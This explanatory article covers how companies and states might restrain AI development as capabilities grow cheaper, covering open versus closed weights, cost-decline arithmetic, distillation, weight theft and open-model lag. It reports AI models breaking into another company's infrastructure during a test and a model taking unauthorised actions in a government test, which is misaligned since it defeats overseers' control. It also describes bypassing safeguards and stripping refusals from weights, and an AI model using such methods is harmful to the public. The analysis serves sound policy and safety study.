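# Restraint by companies and states when AI development becomes widely accessible

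## What restraint means and who would have to exercise it

Restraint in AI development means choosing not to build, release or use a capability, or limiting who may do so. Companies can adopt it voluntarily and states can impose it by law. Both happened in 2026. In April the American developer Anthropic judged a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding flaws in software. Anthropic instead gave it to launch partners and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two later models.

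Both measures acted on a single firm. Only a few organisations can build a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far. But the danger usually comes from a fixed capability, a set level of ability, such as writing a working browser exploit, that stays dangerous however far the frontier advances. Such a capability gets cheaper to reproduce each year. Suppose four careful developers reach one and hold it back, and two years later several hundred companies, ministries and gangs can train a model that has it or download one for free. Whether the earlier caution still protects anybody depends partly on politics, but first on how people make and copy models.

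### Training a model and running it

Modern AI models learn from data instead of following rules written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers build a network of simple processing units in layers and feed it enormous quantities of text, images or audio. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned, but in a form that engineers still understand poorly, so a developer may find out what a model can do only by testing the finished model.

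Training has two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad base of knowledge, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result for particular uses with less computation and a lot more human labour, and here developers teach the model to refuse some requests. The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, written FLOP. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. (A developer can save much of that through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.)

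Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, to train, but can then run on a single cluster of a few. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development and concludes that they should act before training, because inspectors can find a building that holds 100,000 chips but not every copy of a file. Even an honest developer would struggle to prove that it had deleted a model, since ordinary training leaves copies and saved checkpoints on many machines.

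The gap in computing needs between training a model and running it reflects current methods and could narrow. Developers now get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each problem, so someone with forty thousand GPUs can get more use out of the same weights than someone with four.

### Open and closed models

Once the weights exist, the developer decides who gets them. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an app or through software that sends requests to the developer's service. The developer can refuse a request, close an account or shut down the service. With an open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek or Meta's Llama 4, anyone may download, run and modify the weights. People often call these models open source, but that term properly covers the training code and data as well, which most developers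 do not release.

Open release lets researchers inspect a model and test it for faults. A hospital can run the model without sending records to an outside company, and people who could never pay for a training run can adapt it to a minority language. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in favour of open weights adds that customers avoid dependence on a single provider. The letter also concedes that the original developer cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Supporters and critics of open release largely agree that nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have saved.

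Weights can also leak or be stolen. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, according to *AI governance challenges part 3*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. As of December 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft, though the research it reviews suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

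Open and closed models differ most in their safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train refusals into the weights themselves. For closed models, they add filters that check requests and answers, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. They layer these measures because each one can fail. Late in 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers with ten tries still got past the safeguards about half the time. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's side, so they don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model independently.

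### What companies and states can hold back

A company can step in at several points in a model's life, the earliest being before or during training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, after several of its models broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks after incidents of its own. In November, with no incident to prompt it, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

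A developer that has already trained a model can withhold it, and some companies have written this into their safety policies. In the versions current at the start of 2026, Meta promised not to release a model that it rated high-risk and to stop development at the level above. OpenAI promised to halt development at its "critical" tier until its safeguards met the standard for that tier.

Staged release is a milder course, in which the developer starts with a small group of users and then widens it. Mythos Preview went first to people who defend important software. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June 2026 at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A company can also sell a model to everyone and put safeguards around its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, which shares its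 underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the safeguards were meant to keep users away from that model's cybersecurity skills.

None of this works unless the developer keeps control of the weights. For that reason, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts the security of weights and research secrets at the top of its list of ways to limit the spread of dangerous models, along with controlled access and limits on open release. It also lists two ideas that are more speculative: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for new dangerous purposes.

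States often begin by setting a threshold that determines which developers a rule applies to. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two prominent examples. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the American Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set reporting thresholds at 10²⁶. Officials use compute as a proxy for capability largely because they can measure it.

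A licence is stricter, since it makes an activity illegal until the government permits it. Export controls apply the same idea to foreign buyers of chips, chipmaking equipment or access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied them to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials learned of a technique for getting round Fable's safeguards. The order covered every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, and the company said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone. The department relented on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The same month President Trump set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days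 before trusted partners receive them.

States can also bind one another by agreement. Under the regime Barnett describes, governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and verify one another's compliance. Using existing models would remain legal, provided none was catastrophically dangerous.

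### Whose restraint matters

The worry about wide access concerns governments, criminal groups and careless businesses, and they come by dangerous capabilities in different ways.

Governments would have to accept restraint as well as impose it, because they can train their own models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass a billion dollars by 2027, but it grants that a determined state can always build last year's model. A government may also want a model that it never publishes, and rules about public release would not prevent that. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei said his primary concern was that authoritarian governments would build models stronger than America's, and suggested that the most dangerous one might be a model that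 China trains in secret for its army and its security ministry. Amodei's company sells closed models, and some people have accused it of wanting a ban on open ones to protect its business, which he denies.

Criminal groups are unlikely to pay for a frontier training run. They use models that others have built, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by downloading an open model and modifying it. Both criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

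Misuse is intentional harm, but careless businesses can cause harm unintentionally through misconfiguration, which means setting up an AI system with unsafe permissions, exposure or oversight. For example, a firm might give an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, full access to its mail server and customer records, and the agent might delete or send something it should not. One incident can involve both misuse and misconfiguration, as when a thief finds and uses an agent that a firm left exposed.

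The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Refusals and account monitoring depend largely on spotting a suspicious request or customer, and an accident caused by a misconfigured system may involve neither. Content filters prevent some accidents. Much of the remaining prevention is up to whoever installs the system, who can confine it to an isolated environment (sandboxing) or require a person to approve risky steps.

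Skilled organisations get this wrong too. In a British government cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 kept acting as though it were in a simulation after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet, and it took unauthorised actions. Anthropic said it had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had also started moving product engineers to security work in April, months before the incident came to light. It put their number at about 150, and few ordinary businesses could reassign that many.

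### Coverage, durability and time

One can judge any of these measures by whom it covers, how long it lasts and how much time it buys.

Coverage means whether the measure binds everyone who matters. The June export order bound one company, but Anthropic believed that the same bypass would elicit similar capabilities from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. Amodei's proposal for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models faces the same difficulty on a larger scale, and he accepts that it would have to be global and include China to be effective. There is also a gap after development, because company safety policies and compute thresholds set out what developers should do as capability rises but, as *MAIAM* points out, barely address who may then obtain it. The number of actors who matter also depends on the capability, and may grow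 from five, when only five can afford to build it, to a few hundred some years later.

A durable measure survives competition and a change of government. Executive Order 14110 did not, since President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The controls on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days, and the Commerce Department kept the right to bring them back. Company pauses have so far been voluntary decisions by individual firms, which can end them at any time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry instead needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A company can resume a pause and a state can reimpose a control, but nobody can withdraw weights published in the meantime, so a one-week lapse may defeat the purpose of five years of restraint. Barnett classes a state's refusal of international inspection as reversible, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous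 model as almost impossible to reverse.

Another consideration is how long the measure delays the harm, and whether that is long enough to prepare. A developer that withholds a model delays the harm only until a supplier outside the restraint offers the same capability, even if the developer withholds its own model for a decade. In late 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. Nonproliferation policies, which try to keep a capability out of most hands, aim to lengthen the delay. Work on resilience aims to use that time to make society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks or accidents, whoever causes them.

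How much a delay helps defenders prepare depends heavily on the danger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the limited release of Mythos Preview, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May, the month after the launch. Progress then depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Amodei expects biological threats to be much harder to defend against. He worries that a sufficiently capable model might let attackers quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years in the best case. If he is right, a nine-month delay would help a software company a good deal but do little for a vaccine programme.

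## How a capability gets cheaper after it is first reached

A developer that withholds a model does not stop others from training a similar one, and the cost of training it falls quickly. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) collect these figures in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They also include an example of rising costs, since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million.

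More training compute generally makes a better model, so a developer that wants the best one buys more compute every year, and its total spending rises even though each dollar goes further. A developer that only wants to match GPT-3 can spend less as training gets cheaper.

### Where the savings come from

Some of the savings come from cheaper computation. The amount of computation per dollar from GPUs used in machine learning doubles about every two years, an increase by a factor of roughly 1.4 each year. Chips that handle less precise numbers have provided a further gain of up to a factor of ten.

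Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, has mattered more. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The term is a little misleading for language models, because much of the gain comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and public data sets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and newer model designs improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. This is slower than most other estimates, but the experiment covered only pretraining, and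 its largest runs used about a millionth of GPT-4's compute.

Developers also copy one another. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several rivals followed within months. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives both examples and suggests that part of the help comes from knowing that a capability is possible. Secrecy slows copying. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing similar about GPT-4. Even so, researchers who change employers take what they know with them.

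Distillation can save a newcomer more. Epoch AI weakly guesses that it can cut the compute needed several times over.

### The arithmetic of a falling cost

Suppose the first model with some capability costs C₀ to train, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the cost is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Setting this equal to a budget B and solving for t gives the wait until someone with that budget can afford the training run:

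t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln g

Take C₀ as $100 million, about what GPT-4 reportedly cost.

| Years after the first model | Cost if g = 3 | Cost if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $0.46 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $0.08 million |
| 5 | $0.41 million | $0.01 million |

The cost drops below $1 million after about 2.6 years at g = 6 and about 4.2 years at g = 3.

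The wait depends on the logarithm of a group's budget, so large differences in wealth produce fairly small differences in time. At g = 6, a group with a tenth of its rival's money waits only 1.3 years longer. The wait also depends on the logarithm of the starting price. If the first model had cost $1 billion, a group with $1 million would wait 3.9 years instead of 2.6, so the high cost of today's frontier models offers less protection than one might expect.

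The formula is in dollars, but most published estimates of g cover only compute. If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year and chips get 1.4 times cheaper, the combined g is about 8.5 and the wait for the $1 million run falls to roughly 2.2 years. The formula assumes that g stays constant, which is doubtful.

### Estimates of the annual rate

Measuring g is hard because the usual tests of AI models, called benchmarks, soon become too easy to tell new models apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which each model gets one capability number. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute like this:

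capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because models within a generation are built with the same methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

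Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from four models per generation. The estimated improvement is fourfold a year using the value of k from Llama 2 alone, and twentyfold using the value from Llama 3.1. The estimate is higher when compute seems to help less, because better methods must then account for more of the improvement. When Ho and colleagues also allow for statistical error, their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

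Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The low figure comes from an earlier study, also led by Ho, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining. The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. That analysis covers 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the required compute fell. A weighted average across the levels is about 60 times a year, and the median is 16.

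The gap between those two averages is a reason to treat them with caution. The estimated decline was about twofold a year at one capability level and about 30,000-fold at another, each based on a handful of models. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 drove the result, because their developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made other models look efficient by comparison. Rerunning the analysis without those two models lowered the mean to 44 and left the median at 16. The commenter forecast a thirteenfold drop over the following year for one capability level, so the disagreement was more about the method than the likely rate. The analysis gives an overall estimate of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

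The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Estimates of progress at the frontier measure how much better methods help the leading developers. Catch-up estimates like MIRI's measure how soon others can match an older model with less compute, so they include the benefit of copying and of learning from stronger models. The spread of a dangerous capability depends on catch-up, which is a reason to think the threefold figure is too low for this purpose. On the other hand, developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which makes catching up look easier than it is. Newer models also tend to use more computation when answering a question, which measures of training compute leave out.

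Another complication is that some methods help more as training gets larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for other methods, a small developer gains less than the headline rates suggest, and g should shrink as the required training run gets smaller. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. That mostly limits who can discover them, because a small developer can adopt a method after a large one has tested it.

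Epoch AI's best guess in early 2026 was that the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. At tenfold a year, a $100 million model would cost $1 million after two years. A 60-fold annual fall seems unlikely to last, since it would reduce the cost to $463 after three years.

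These figures are based largely on models from 2025 and earlier, and progress may have sped up since. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how well a model compresses text before any post-training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In a forum reply, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a lot of spare compute at once. Either way, the data show one leading developer's progress, and a faster frontier does not by itself make an older capability cheaper to match.

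### Who gains, and what policy can aim at

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys a better model, which helps the largest developers as much as anyone.

In one illustration, a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and at first none can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches X, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer is well past X and has probably found other capabilities, some of them dangerous, that nobody else has. Real leaders also raise their spending faster than anyone else, which widens the gap. So small developers can all end up with X without ever catching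 the leaders. Epoch AI similarly doubts that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency, but its doubt is about competing at the frontier, not about reaching X later.

Danger does not always start with the biggest spenders. An early version of AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used, and Pilz and colleagues worry that such specialised biological models could help someone develop a weapon. For a capability like that, C₀ is low and there may be hardly any wait before it becomes widely accessible.

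Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies that target the frontier of AI from those that target a fixed capability. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing, or to limit how many developers can compete at the top, can concentrate on the few organisations with the largest clusters. But if the aim is to keep novices from getting the help they would need to engineer smallpox, the number of people to watch grows every year. Toner considers export controls on chips useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

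Misuse falls mostly under the second heading because an attacker needs a model that is good enough for the attack, and that model remains just as useful when a better one exists elsewhere. Toner compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up scrutinising anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

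If defenders use newer models to find and fix flaws in their software, an exploit that worked last year may fail, and hackers need more skill. Toner accepts that this can help in some cases, as part of preparing for a capability before it spreads. It's less promising in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

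Governments could also try to slow the fall in cost. Barnett's immediate proposals, such as tracking AI chips, do not go this far. But if governments later decided to halt AI development, the regime Barnett describes would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or lets developers spread training across many small clusters. This would lower g in the formula. If g fell from 6 to 2, the wait for the $1 million run would increase from 2.6 years to 6.6. Enforcement would be easier because relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, and inspectors could interview them regularly. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, states could run secret programmes, and restrictions on human researchers would do much less once AI can do the research. Without restrictions on research, governments would have to keep lowering any compute limit,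 potentially until it covered a single consumer GPU.

### Costs outside the final training run

The formula gives the cost of one successful training run by people who already know what to do. But AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. The same was true of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. They spent much more on experiments than on their final runs, even though they could follow methods that others had pioneered.

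The same essay cautions against stories of very cheap models and calls many of the claims about DeepSeek-R1's low cost overstated. R1 became famous in 2025 for rivalling o1 on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. A tenfold reduction within months is large, but it covers only training compute.

Staff and data cost money too. Junior researchers earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten salaries at DeepSeek's rates would use up the $1 million budget within a year, leaving nothing to rent chips. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated tasks used to train models.

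Adding a fixed overhead F to the formula shows how much this matters:

total cost = F + C₀ / gᵗ

If F is $5 million (a figure chosen only for illustration) and g = 6, the total cost is about $22 million after one year, $7.8 million after two and $5.5 million after three. It never falls below $5 million, however efficient training becomes. An overhead of that size would keep out most criminal groups and ordinary businesses, but it would be a minor expense for a government or a large company.

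The overhead also shrinks over time, because each new open model recipe or public data set spares later developers some of the work. At least one of each was published every year from 2019 to 2025, which is how Patel and Han could run their experiment. More importantly, only those who train a model themselves bear the overhead. Someone who obtains finished weights pays only to run them, and that cost is falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running frontier models at a given level of benchmark performance has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

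## How capable models spread, and why safeguards do not spread with them

Most groups that want a capable model will never train one from scratch. They can download weights that a developer has published, train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, or steal the weights of a closed model.

### Published weights

Downloading takes the least effort. Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, released its Kimi K3 model in mid-2026, and Forkast gives the size of the weights as 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory takes at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that many, but cloud companies rent them by the hour, and smaller models need far fewer.

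These models also cost little to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

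Only the developer, or a law that binds the developer, can block this route, and only before release.

### Distillation

Distillation requires access to a stronger model and enough compute to train a weaker one on its answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model is disputed.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.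 The developers mostly tried to copy Claude's skill at coding, using tools and working as an agent. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can be used to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

These totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. It also shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies, checks some kinds of customers more strictly, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but they seem unlikely to end it, because distillers want much the same answers as paying customers.

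The accusation comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and in some cases confirmation from other companies. It also favours export controls on chips, which it argues limit distillation as well as ordinary training. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places the episode in a long-running debate about "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins".

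A distilled model is an imperfect copy, because it learns only from the stronger model's answers to the questions the distiller asked, and the stronger model may refuse some of them. Kimi K3 may be an example. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. K3 did well on general tests, but in a British and American government evaluation in July it failed all 41 attempts to write an exploit that takes full control of a program. The most capable models managed 20 of the 41 on average, according to the American standards agency NIST. The Decoder suggests that K3 learned mostly from Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent work.

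If so, safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of dangerous skills through distillation, since a model that refuses to write exploits gives other models none to learn from. But the delay may be short. Three months later, Moonshot's next model was far better at writing exploits.

### Theft of weights

A thief needs access to the developer's systems or help from an employee who has it. Theft yields an exact copy with no lag, possibly of a model that the developer judged too dangerous to release. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study for the RAND Corporation by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways of attacking a developer and describes five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that might stop the most capable states.

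The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. Sending 1.4 terabytes out of a building takes about three hours at one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about 130 days, which gives guards a fair chance of noticing. This limit doesn't stop an insider from walking out with a drive, so developers also need to restrict who can access the weights.

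A stolen model may spread less widely than a published one. A state that steals a model for its own army has little reason to share it and might keep the theft secret. But a criminal group might sell copies, and the people who leaked Meta's LLaMA in 2023 posted it online.

### Measuring the lag

Publication is the easiest way for capable models to spread, so how fast they spread depends largely on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. AISI measures this lag by giving both kinds of model the same tests, finding the closed model that the open one matches, and counting the months between their release dates.

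AISI based its July 2026 estimate on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking cryptography, with five attempts at each. It also used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to complete an attack from first entry to final goal. One range requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, from February, on the short tasks, but on the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

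That estimate left open whether open models would follow as quickly after April, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. By December one open model had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's new model, whose weights came out in November, with a restricted Anthropic model from June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the scores. On a small corporate network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is too small a difference to mean much. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Neither model broke into the hardest range, although two newer OpenAI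 models had.

AISI concluded that open-weight models were still about as far behind closed ones as before, while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of December 2026 sometime in 2027.

Other groups use different measures. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability and another of cybersecurity capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the cybersecurity result in *The Epoch Brief*. Lyptus Research, whose work is described by The Decoder, rates models by how long a human would need to do the hacking tasks the models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time between the public release of a model's weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model with the same general score.

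| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber tasks and ranges | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and ranges | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder | Length of cyber task | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General index | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
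| Raschka | General index | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure different abilities. Epoch AI finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than in general ability, and K3's results in July fit that pattern. The general figures therefore probably understate the lag in hacking ability.

The lag also depends on the dates it is measured between. Raschka's two figures describe the same model, K3.1 Pro. Its lag was 64 days when the weights came out, then grew by a day each day because no better open model had appeared. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag from a capability's first appearance inside a company is therefore longer. The choice of open model can also change the lag a lot. Amazon's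 Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it was released.

The gap in ability between open and closed models depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the lag. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task the best models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, and it estimates that open models lag by the same amount of time, so open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. If progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, open models fall further behind in ability, but any given capability still reaches the public the same number of months after closed models attain it.

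Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, doubt that a single trend line can describe how open models catch up with closed ones. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a closed developer made an advance that others later learned to copy. In each era, open models took about half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the era before. On this view, a measurement taken soon after a breakthrough can differ greatly from one taken a few months later, even if the underlying trend has not changed.

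Benchmarks that have become too easy can also hide a difference between models. Epoch AI gives this as one reason some people thought Mythos Preview was barely ahead of GPT-5.5, when it was much better at writing exploits. AISI's July tests may understate what the open models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. A determined attacker might do somewhat better. But the ranges have no human defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

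### Why the safeguards stay behind

A developer that publishes weights hands over everything the model has learned, while the filters and account monitoring stay behind on its own servers.

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so anyone who copies the weights also gets the refusals. But developers usually add refusals late in training, on top of abilities the model already has. Further training can weaken the refusals while leaving the abilities largely intact, and it takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

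Sometimes there are no safeguards to remove. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so the testers did not need to modify or trick it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused occasionally, but this had little effect on the results.

Open models are also harder to repair. When someone finds a way past a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix the fault for every customer at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it.

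Distillation loses safeguards in a different way, because the new model imitates the original's answers and a distiller has no reason to collect refusals. Anthropic therefore expects few of Claude's protections to carry over. Someone who stole the weights would also get the trained refusals, but could remove them as easily as anyone else with the weights.

### Building protection into the weights

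If refusals are easy to remove, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a small classifier to select which ones to drop. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

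The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on the subject that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what earlier protections, added after pre-training, had withstood. They also did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best when the information is hard to find and the attacker doesn't already have it. It would not much hinder a state laboratory with its own documents and plenty of compute. It's also unclear how well the result holds for models hundreds of times larger, which can work out more from the remaining data.

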